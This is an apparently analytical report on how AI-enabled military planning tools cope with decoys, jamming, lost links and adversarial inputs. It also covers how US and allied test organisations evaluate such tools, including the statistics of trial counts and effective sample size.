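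The hardest inputs to prepare for are those unlike the training data. *Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine* (UT Austin Radionavigation Lab, July 2026) described Russian lorries painted in stripes to confuse image-recognition models. Todd Humphreys of the lab pointed out that striped lorries are unlikely to appear in training data, so a model may not recognise them. Developers can add pictures of striped lorries and retrain the model, but this works only until the opponent changes the paint.

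*SABER*, a research programme outline from DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, separates this kind of deliberate manipulation from natural changes in the data, such as new weather or terrain. Much work has gone into making systems robust to natural changes. Researchers have shown since 2014 that someone who controls a model's input can manipulate its output, but mostly in controlled conditions. DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) adds that the researchers usually had complete control of the data and access to the model's inner workings, which an enemy may lack. Such attacks might therefore work less well in the field, but they might also do more harm there, because nobody has fully explored what an adversary could achieve by combining them.

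DARPA concluded that the operational risks remain "largely unknown". Its SABER programme is meant to investigate them by building a red team, a group that plays the attacker, to assess AI systems in realistic settings. DARPA announced the 24-month, four-stage programme in March 2025. SABER covers autonomous ground and air vehicles, so even good results would apply only indirectly to planning software. No results appear to be public.

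### Decoys and independent sources

Decoys are the best-documented form of misleading data in the war in Ukraine. In November 2024, AP's *Operation False Target* reported that a Russian factory was making hundreds of decoy drones to overwhelm Ukrainian air defences. According to *AP*, Ukrinform's summary of the investigation, some contained rags or foam, and radar could not distinguish them from armed drones. A person familiar with Russian production and a Ukrainian electronics specialist both estimated that more than half of the drones sent were decoys. If a tool had recommended one interceptor for every radar track, more than half of the interceptors would have been used on decoys.

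Another radar of the same kind would not have helped, since it would have made the same mistake. Sources are independent only if they fail for different reasons. A camera might see what a radar cannot, and an opponent who wants to fool both has to build a more expensive decoy. But according to a Modern War Institute article, moderately good decoys can work against advanced surveillance, partly because the defender has limited processing power and jamming interferes with the sensors.

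When no second source is available, the software can widen its uncertainty and plan against a region instead of a point. Designers sometimes underestimate how much this restricts planning. A solver given a 15-kilometre circle around every aircraft may report that no safe route exists. That may be the right answer, but a staff under pressure will be tempted to turn the setting off. The tool would be more helpful if it also identified which missing report would reopen a route.

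### Local copies at forward units

Forward units can keep working through a lost link if they hold their own copies of the data and the software. In the Army's Next Generation Command and Control prototype, some vehicles serve as "hubs" that carry enough computing power to run applications locally. Other vehicles connect to the hubs as "spokes" (Bailey and Walker, 2026, *Ivy Mass exercises NGC2 at division scale*). The Air Force had a similar idea in edgeONE, a local backup for its main cloud.

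The Ivy Sting 5 exercise tested the Army's version. The organisers removed satellite and commercial communications for one phase and cut a unit off from higher headquarters. The team led by Anduril, which supplies the system, reported that information continued to flow locally (ASDNews, 2026). However, the team was describing its own product and did not report any measure of the decisions that followed.

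Local copies become inconsistent with each other when the links are down. Two brigades that cannot communicate may both assign the same tanker to their helicopters, and each brigade's plan will look feasible on its own screen. Headquarters can prevent this by dividing scarce resources before the links fail, but one brigade's tanker may then sit idle while the other brigade needs it.

### Jamming that looked like a fault

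A forward unit also has to recognise when its communications are under attack. In May 2026 the Army subjected its 4th Infantry Division to jamming and cyberattacks in Ivy Mass, an exercise in Colorado. Breaking Defense's *Inside the Army’s efforts to jam its own forces* reports that the attackers had a dozen high-powered jammers and 11 cyber teams. They did especially well when they only partly disrupted communications. Soldiers assumed that their equipment was faulty and spent their time troubleshooting, although they had sensors that could have detected the jamming and other gear to counter it. Lieutenant Colonel John Brasher, who led the opposing force, said partial disruption was more useful to him than a complete shutdown, because a unit that knows it has lost its network will look for another way to communicate.

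A planning tool on such a network would receive some reports and miss others. In one respect this is worse than receiving none, because the map still changes and so looks current. The Army is developing algorithms to tell users whether a system is down or under attack. Until those work, a simpler warning can use time limits. Each local copy can run its own clock and display a message such as "Do not use for air routes: last aircraft update four minutes ago". The copy must generate the message itself because a warning from headquarters would have to travel over the broken link.

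Checking when reports arrive cannot detect false ones that arrive on time. A compromised program cannot be relied on to warn users about itself, so a separate program has to check it, or an officer has to test it with a problem whose answer she already knows.

After the warning, people need a fallback. Army units have a PACE plan, which lists primary, alternate, contingency and emergency means of communication. At Ivy Mass, soldiers had to work down that list under pressure. Some of the interference came from a small device fitted into vehicles' communications cables, which imitated jamming without disturbing civilian networks. *Emulating the invisible threat* (Feeney, 2026) quotes a team leader who said that reports up the chain of command about overcoming interference rose from two or three in a typical exercise to hundreds. The increase is good evidence that soldiers got practice, but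 it does not measure how well they coped, because more interference also produces more reports.

The equivalent practice for a planning staff is to build a plan from paper maps, fuel tables and voice radio. Major General Patrick Ellis, who commands the division, told Breaking Defense that technology alone would not solve the problem. Some of his remedies are old, such as moving to higher ground.

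### Mission command when the link fails

Data fusion encourages an armed force to send all its data to one place. Lingel and colleagues called the air operations centre a "single point of failure" for that reason in 2020. The US Army addresses the same danger among its commanders through mission command, in which subordinates make their own decisions within the commander's intent, even when nobody can reach them.

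In the rescue, the helicopter leader loses contact with headquarters at 0250. The commander's intent was to bring the pilot home before dawn without starting a wider fight. The leader can switch to another valley, because that serves the intent and uses only her own aircraft. She cannot request another eight minutes of jamming or a cyber effect. A good local planning tool would remove those options and keep the ones that need nobody else's permission.

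Central control still has advantages. Headquarters may know that another flight is using the second valley, or that jamming a certain frequency would cut off the pilot's radio. The leader has fresher knowledge of the weather and of who is shooting at her. Because neither has the whole picture, it helps a commander to identify which decisions can safely wait for the link to return. The leader cannot wait to change valleys, but she should probably wait before attacking an air-defence site outside the original plan.

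Matei and Reed argue for sending each unit only the information it needs. They cite the finding that more information improves decisions up to a point and then makes them worse. A smaller feed is easier for a tired captain to read and for a weak radio link to carry. But if the link fails, the captain has only what headquarters sent earlier, chosen for a situation that may have changed. The unit could store more information locally than the screen normally shows, so that the captain can open the rest when the link is down.

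Army doctrine, as they describe it, also makes mission command depend on competence, mutual trust and shared understanding. A unit has to build these before its radio fails. If senior officers have used a good picture of the battlefield to direct every small move, their subordinates will have had little practice at deciding for themselves.

### Two Starlink cut-offs

Ukraine offers wartime evidence about lost links, although neither of its clearest cases began with jamming. On 24 July 2025 an internal software failure took down Starlink, the SpaceX satellite internet service that Ukrainian units rely on heavily. Hunder (2025) reported in *Ukraine says Starlink's global outage hit its military communications* that service to the front was out for about two and a half hours. Robert Brovdi, commander of Ukraine's drone forces, wrote that combat missions went ahead without video and that units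 used strike drones for reconnaissance. According to Polskie Radio, another drone commander said his unit postponed several missions.

Oleksandr Dmitriev, who founded a system that gathers video from thousands of drone crews, said that without the internet the ability to conduct combat operations was "practically gone". Brovdi's account suggests only a partial loss. Both men wanted alternatives that did not depend on a single service.

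The second case affected Russia. On 5 February 2026, SpaceX cut off terminals that were not registered in Ukraine, which contributed to worse communications among Russian units, according to OSW (2026), a Polish research centre. The Insider's *No connection* reports that decisions slowed, especially on strikes against moving targets behind the front, and that some troops went back to radios and field telephones. Some replacement dishes were so large that they helped reveal command posts' positions.

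The effect on the fighting is harder to judge. Ukraine's general staff recorded 338 engagements on 1 February and no more than 200 a day in the following week. The average for January and February was about 180 a day, so the 1 February figure was unusually high and the drop is weak evidence of a collapse in the fighting. Estimates of the ground Ukrainian forces regained that week run from 49 square kilometres to more than 200, but Ukraine had moved large forces into the area, which may explain part of the gain. Russian officials denied that the cut-off had made their drone units less effective.

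*Drone Warfare And Officer Training* concludes from the war that drones have shifted authority to lower levels while making those levels depend on technology that is vulnerable to electronic warfare. CSIS's *How Russia Is Reshaping Command and Control for AI-Enabled Warfare* reports that Russia no longer gives priority to building a single comprehensive automated command system. None of these accounts measures what happened to plans that software had recommended.

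### Ten days at Fort Irwin

In the largest recent American test, about 10,000 soldiers used the Army's new command system at Fort Irwin in July 2026, during Project Convergence Capstone 6. Ellis told reporters that the shared picture of friendly and enemy positions worked well and let his forces move and fire faster, according to Axios' *Army turns "the dials up" on next-gen networking in California desert* (2026). DefenseScoop's *‘Ready, but not done’* (2026), based on a reporter's four days there, describes soldiers' accounts of semi-frequent connection problems, overheated equipment and applications that lacked some of the data they needed. Some soldiers cooled their antennas with T-shirts soaked in iced water. Heat can therefore cause data to go missing even without enemy action, and the tool needs the same safeguards in either case.

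The Army announced that the system was ready to spread to more units, though the U.S. Army's *Army leaders* (2026) also quotes Ellis describing it as "functional but not optimized". More than 100 assessors collected data during the exercise, but the Army has not published how often recommended plans remained valid when links failed or reports were false. The Air Force has not published such a figure from its sprints either. Armed forces have a good reason to classify these results, because a list of what defeats a system would help an opponent.

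Even the classified record may have gaps. At Ivy Mass, domestic restrictions ruled out real GPS jamming, so the Army used devices that imitated it. At Fort Irwin, simulated forces supplied much of the network traffic, but Borgeson (2026) reports in *Simulated threat environment pushes the Army's NGC2 network to its limits* that the Army was still developing its simulation of complex network failures. Lieutenant Colonel Charles Timm, who led the simulation team, hoped to have a better model by the next experiment.

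## Testing and approval before operational use

Before a headquarters relies on planning software, testers have to find out how often its plans would work, including when communications links fail or reports are false. In developmental testing, the builders and the programme office look for faults while these are still cheap to fix. In operational testing, ordinary users try the system in conditions as close to war as testers can arrange. In the United States, the office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), oversees operational testing and reports to Congress and the defense secretary. Its rules for testing AI are in *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024).

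### From a component to a live exercise

Suppose an air force wants to approve a tool for diverting aircraft. Testers start with its components, such as the program that reads jamming schedules out of messages. Under the manual, developers train a model on one set of data, tune it on a second and share a third with the testers. The testers keep a further, independent set to themselves so that nobody can build the program to pass the test. This set includes unfamiliar and faulty inputs as well as ordinary ones. A good score shows that the program reads messages accurately, but not that the tool's plans work. CNAS (2025), a Washington research institute, warns that technical measures may not track operational performance.

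Integration tests check whether the components work together. If the message reader records the reopening of field S in local time and the solver reads it as Greenwich time, each program could pass its own tests and the aircraft could still arrive at a closed field. The manual also tells testers to consider the effects of compressing a model or moving it to different hardware, as engineers might do to fit it into an Army vehicle. These tests can reveal bad connections between programs, but not whether an officer would notice the resulting bad plan.

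Battle managers have to use the tool during testing. The manual's list of things to evaluate includes whether users can predict the system's actions, and whether they recognise and react to unexpected ones. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) adds that surveys are often the only way to evaluate workload, fatigue and frustration. But an officer who enjoys using a tool may still miss its errors, and a week of user tests cannot show how carefully that officer will check plans after six months.

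Simulations and wargames let testers repeat situations that are too rare or dangerous to stage, but the results depend on the simulator and the opponent. *How AI Will Change the Way the Air Force Does Wargames* (Losey, 2026) quotes Eliahu Niewood, who directs the Air Force's studies and analysis, as saying in November 2026 that the fog of war is not something "we really know how to incorporate". *Military service members to square off against AI in 'Mindgame' tournament* (Harper, 2026) describes a Marine Corps competition, scheduled for December 2026 to April 2027, against an AI that adapts its strategy. An adaptive opponent can expose plans that work only against a scripted opponent, but both sides still play by the simulator's rules, so testers have to compare the simulator's predictions with physical tests. In fiscal year 2025, DOT&E rejected one test plan and one master plan because there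 were too few resources for this work.

Someone must also judge the simulated battles. In *Data Analysis and Performance Evaluation of Simulation Deduction Based on LLMs*, Zhang and Li (2025) of China Electronics Technology Group had language models write the evaluations. Three people and three other language models marked the reports, with 30 per cent of the marks for accurate analysis and 20 per cent for attractive layout. A report could therefore earn 4 out of 10 for accuracy and still score 8.2 overall if it got full marks for everything else.

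In security tests, specialists scan the code and try to break into the system. They can miss flaws, so a test that finds none does not prove the system is secure. The results also apply only to the version they examined.

Live exercises add real radios, heat and tired soldiers, but they are expensive, so each one yields few trials. Safety rules and off-limits networks restrict them further. The Army's test command found the data links of the Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2) prototype "resilient and effective" in an exercise in early 2026. According to GAO, the command also noted in its evaluation that the Army had not stressed those links to their fullest capacity, so the finding applies only up to the load the Army tested.

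After testing, an official decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. This approval adds no evidence about how well the tool works. The official should specify which software version, task, users and conditions it covers. Otherwise, a tool that passed tests for planning aircraft transfers between friendly airfields may be used to plan strikes, because both tasks count as "planning".

The manual requires a plan for monitoring the system after approval and criteria for when to test it again. Testers are to support timely detection of changes in the incoming data and ways to return to an earlier version. Real operations expose the system to conditions that no exercise can copy, but the right answer often remains unknown. If an officer rejects a plan, nobody learns whether it would have worked, and an error like the one at Minab may be discovered only after people have died.

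### Six measures

A single accuracy score cannot support an approval. Testers of a planning tool would need at least the following.

| Measure | What testers could do | Example of a bad result |
|---|---|---|
| Plan validity | Have two assessors mark each plan by a standard set in advance, without knowing who or what wrote it | They disagree about 30 plans in 100 |
| Worst cases | Search for conditions in which the tool fails and estimate the harm | Validity is 99%, but every failure would strand an aircraft |
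| Calibration | Group plans by their stated chance of success and count the successes | Of 100 plans labelled "90%", 78 succeed |
| Detection of planted errors | Mix known bad plans into the reviewers' work | Reviewers catch 60% in the first hour and 20% in the sixth |
| Joint performance | Compare crews alone, software alone, and crews using the software | Crews with the software do worse than the software alone |
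| Behaviour under interference | Cut links, delay reports or insert false ones on a test network | The tool keeps offering ten options after its data stops updating |

Chance alone would not explain the calibration result. If the 90 percent label were right, the typical error in a group of 100 plans would be 3 percentage points. The result was 78 percent, which is 12 points below the label, or four times the typical error.

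### 299 plans without a failure

If each plan independently has a probability *p* of being valid, the chance that *n* plans in a row are valid is *p*ⁿ. To show with 95 per cent confidence that *p* is at least 99 per cent, testers need a run so long that a tool at exactly 99 per cent would complete it by luck no more than 5 per cent of the time:

0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, or n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.99 = 298.1

That takes 299 independent trials without a failure. The number rises steeply with the standard.

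| Validity to be shown, with 95% confidence | Trials needed, with no failures |
|---|---|
| 90% | 29 |
| 97% | 99 |
| 99% | 299 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 |

A good tool can fail this test. One whose true validity rate is 99.5 per cent has only a 22 per cent chance of getting through 299 trials without a failure. Testers can allow one failure if they raise the number of trials to 473, but they must choose the rule beforehand. If they keep testing until the results look good, the 95 per cent confidence level no longer holds.

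The Air Force has not published how many plans the 97 per cent figure from its third sprint is based on. If assessors had passed 97 of 100 independent plans, one could be 95 per cent confident only that the tool's true pass rate was above about 92 per cent.

Comparing two rates, *p*₁ and *p*₂, can take far more trials. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level, each side needs roughly

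n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Testers could detect a gap as wide as 97 against 48 per cent with about ten problems for each side of the comparison. If officers using the software reached 92 per cent and the software alone reached 90, testers would need about 3,200 problems for each. Using the same problems for both reduces the number needed, but testers will rarely be able to tell from a few days of exercises whether officers improve on a good program's results.

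### Six thousand answers to twenty problems

These calculations assume independent trials, an assumption that is easy to violate when testing planning software. Two companies in the second Air Force sprint each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems, and a single oversight, such as failing to account for cloud over a target, could make hundreds of them unworkable.

Statisticians adjust for this with an effective sample size, the number of independent trials that would carry as much information. For *k* problems with *m* answers each, it is

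n(effective) = km ÷ [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

Here ρ is the correlation between answers to the same problem. It is 0 if one answer's validity is no guide to another's, and 1 if all the answers succeed or fail together. With 20 problems, 300 answers each and a correlation of 0.5,

6,000 ÷ (1 + 299 × 0.5) = 39.9

so the 6,000 answers are worth about 40.

| Correlation between answers to one problem | What 6,000 answers to 20 problems are worth |
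|---|---|
| 0 | 6,000 |
| 0.1 | 194 |
| 0.5 | 40 |
| 1 | 20 |

Generating more answers to the same 20 problems hardly helps, because at a correlation of 0.5 the effective number of trials can never exceed 20 ÷ 0.5, or 40. If all 6,000 answers were valid, an analyst who ignored the correlation would report a validity of at least 99.95 per cent, but 40 flawless trials support a lower bound of only about 93 per cent. To reach the equivalent of 299 trials at that correlation, testers would need at least 150 different problems.

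Repeated simulations have the same weakness. Zhang and Li's data came from five cases with ten trials each. If the correlation within each case were 0.5, those 50 trials would provide about as much information as nine independent ones. Tests of people also have this weakness. If four officers each review 24 planted errors and the correlation within each officer's results is 0.2, the 96 reviews provide about as much information as 17 independent ones, because four people cannot represent a whole force.

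### Who tests, and under which rules

Each US service has its own test organisation, such as the Army Test and Evaluation Command. For programmes on its oversight list, DOT&E reviews the test plans and writes an independent evaluation. The Chief Digital and AI Office, since renamed the Super Intelligence Office, issues guidance and methods for testing AI. In March 2026 Deputy Secretary Feinberg ordered it to take over oversight of Maven as well, so the office that advises on testing now has a stake in the success of a programme of its own. According to CSET, Defense Secretary Hegseth's AI strategy memo of January 2026 gives the office authority to open up access to the department's data. This could help testers, who need realistic data that the developers have not used.

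Manual 5000.101, as issued in December 2024, concentrates on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, and excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning until test procedures for them mature. It therefore covers a classifier that labels a transmitter as a jammer, but not the newest planning tools, such as a language model that drafts the plan for dealing with that jammer. General testing rules still apply to the language model, but they lack this manual's detail. DOT&E announced in March 2026 that it would overhaul its manuals.

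Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons does not fill the gap, because it appears not to cover software that only recommends a strike. The manual is consistent with that reading, since it covers AI-enabled systems in general and requires test plans to satisfy the directive only "when applicable". If engineers connected the tool's output directly to a weapon, the tool might count as part of the weapon system, and the directive could then apply.

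Britain's rule is broader. The Ministry of Defence's 2024 directive *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (JSP 936) covers AI across defence and throughout a system's life, whether or not the software is a weapon. NATO's revised AI strategy, also from 2024, calls for alliance-wide testing and evaluation arrangements. Both are policy documents and contain no test results for a planning tool.

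In May 2025 Hegseth ordered DOT&E to shrink to 30 civilians. His memo, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), justified the cut by citing redundant and non-essential functions that slowed the delivery of weapons. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) lists 89 authorised civilian posts before the order, 30 in June 2025 and 45 by January 2026. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) gives a higher starting figure of 126 posts, 106 of them filled. Staff told GAO's auditors that they now had more programmes, some in fields they did not know. The gaps they described included electronic warfare, which is a problem for anyone testing multi-domain planning tools.

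DOT&E's oversight list shrank from 265 programmes in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025. Some of the programmes removed had ended or merged, so the drop overstates the loss of scrutiny. But only 15 of roughly 110 programmes on a fast-track prototyping route were on the list in February 2026, according to Defense News' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*. DOT&E's annual report has no chapter on Maven or NGC2 among its department-wide and Army programmes, so it gives the public no independent evaluation of either system. Other testers have examined NGC2.

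### The Army's "very high risk" prototype

On 5 September 2025 Gabriele Chiulli, the Army technology official responsible for authorising the NGC2 prototype, wrote an internal memo about its security. According to BNN Bloomberg's *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system 'very high risk'* (2025), a Reuters report on the memo, any authorised user could open every application and all the data, whatever their clearance, and the system kept no log of what they did. It also hosted outside companies' applications that the Army had not assessed. One had 25 high-severity flaws in its code, and three others each had more than 200 flaws that still needed assessment. Chiulli concluded that an opponent might gain lasting, undetectable access, and that the Army should treat the platform as "very high risk".

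For a planning tool, the missing log matters as much as the open access. If someone changed a jamming schedule and the next plan failed, investigators could not find out who made the change or whether it was an attack.

Anduril, which leads the team behind the prototype, replied that the memo was outdated and that it had already addressed the concerns. Palantir said nobody had found vulnerabilities in its own platform. Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer and Chiulli's superior, said the memo was part of a process that helped the Army rank and reduce the flaws. That is a fair defence of a prototype, but because security tests are meant to find such problems before wide use, it is also a reason to complete the test before the system spreads.

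The same month, Anduril published an article about a live-fire exercise in which soldiers using the prototype fired 26 howitzer missions and, by the company's account, worked much faster than crews with older equipment. Both accounts can be accurate, because the exercise measured how fast a crew could fire, not whether an intruder could read the network.

A year later, Army officials described a stricter routine in Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026). They said that every application goes through code scans, risk assessments and technical reviews, and that security teams keep scanning it after it is in use. During recent testing, monitoring software detected unusual behavior in one application and isolated it while investigators checked whether it was compromised. This shows that the monitoring can work, but to estimate how often it does, testers would have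 to plant faults and count how many go undetected.

### A new model inside Maven

A system can also need new tests when nobody has found a fault in it. Anthropic's Claude had supplied Maven's language-model functions on classified networks. In 2026 Anthropic refused a contract change that would have allowed "any lawful use" and would have removed its restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons. According to CSIS, the Pentagon then designated the company a supply-chain risk, which obliges suppliers to remove Claude from their Pentagon work. The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026) reports that a divided appeals court upheld the designation in September.

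SpaceX, OpenAI and Google have agreed to provide models for classified networks, but in the spring it was unclear which of them, if any, would power Maven. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, said that integrating a model into classified systems takes a lot of work and the department would never again depend on a single model. The dispute was about terms of use, so a replacement might plan better or worse than Claude.

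An equal score would not show that the new model behaves like the old one, because the two could fail on different problems. Suppose each produces valid plans for 291 of the same 300 problems, or 97 per cent. If their failures do not overlap, their results differ on 18 problems. Reviewers who have learned to check for the old model's nine failures would be checking for the wrong ones. Models also differ in how readily they escalate and in what their content filters block, and a prompt that engineers tuned for one may work badly with another.

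After a change of language model, the Pentagon would need to rerun the problems in which the model reads messages, drafts plans or explains them, then repeat the security tests and the tests with planted errors. It would not have to repeat tests of the radios or the solver's arithmetic, which a new model does not change. No comparison of plans from before and after the change appears to be public.

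Palantir says its software works with many different models, which makes models easier to replace but increases the amount of testing. If three interchangeable models each perform eight functions, there are 24 combinations to test. Showing 99 per cent validity for each combination would take at least 7,176 trials in total, and a supplier's next update could make some of the results obsolete. Programs can score trials that depend on fuel and timing, but people have to score those that require judgement.

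### Testing first or fielding early

In July 2026, Army Secretary Dan Driscoll said the biggest risk to national security was moving too slowly, according to the U.S. Army. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco also recommend putting decision-support tools into command centres during real operations, so that users can work out good practices and engineers can learn from them.

The best argument for fielding a tool early is that real users find problems no tester thought of. An early version of the Army's tablet software made soldiers type long passwords in combat gloves inside moving vehicles, and commanders pressed the suppliers to change it. Delay also prolongs the use of worse methods. If the old method produces 100 bad plans in every 1,000 and the new one produces 40, a staff that keeps using the old method during a delay makes 60 avoidable bad plans for every 1,000 it produces.

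US Transportation Command, which moves troops and cargo, went further than the Army during the war with Iran. It put data specialists beside its operators and asked for a first version of each tool within 24 hours. *Tech expert 'embeds' prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators* (Vincent, 2026) reports that they built about 33 applications in two weeks. One summarised the previous day's movements in about 15 seconds, a job that had taken four or five people hours. The command's data chief supplied these figures, which cover output and speed but not errors. Another tool picked out diplomatic cables that might affect flights. If it missed an overflight restriction, that could send an aircraft the wrong way.

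Advocates of testing before fielding can cite DOT&E's record. In fiscal year 2025, the office judged the operational effectiveness of 11 systems of various kinds and found four fully effective, four partly effective and three ineffective. In 10 of its 28 system reports, it had too little data from early fielding and early tests for a full assessment, so fielding a system first does not guarantee that anyone will collect the evidence later. DOT&E's staff also told GAO that the services might use the fast-track route to avoid certain tests. Once thousands of people depend on a tool, a commander who learns of a serious fault may have no trained staff left to do the work by hand.

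The two sides disagree more about which errors a force can accept discovering in use than about testing itself. If the software schedules a cargo flight badly, the flight arrives late, someone notices that evening, and the staff can correct the next schedule. Early fielding with close monitoring makes sense for this kind of task. A wrong target may go unnoticed for weeks, and nobody can reverse the strike, so the force needs evidence that the software is reliable before using it for targeting.

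Some of the delay is also avoidable. GAO found that Pentagon test policies did not fully follow the leading practices of involving testers early and testing repeatedly during development. Congress has considered applying financial pressure through a draft defence act in December 2025, which would have withheld half of NGC2's development funds until the Army reported to lawmakers (The Washington Times, 2025).

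A headquarters can get realistic data on a high-stakes tool without acting on its plans by running the software in shadow. The software plans for the day's real problems, and the staff see its plans only after they have made their own decisions. At ten separate problems a day, 299 trials would take a month. But this can't test whether the plans would mislead officers, because officers see them too late to use them. Before anyone used the plans in an operation, testers would still have to run an exercise in which officers see them in time to act on them, with errors planted in some.
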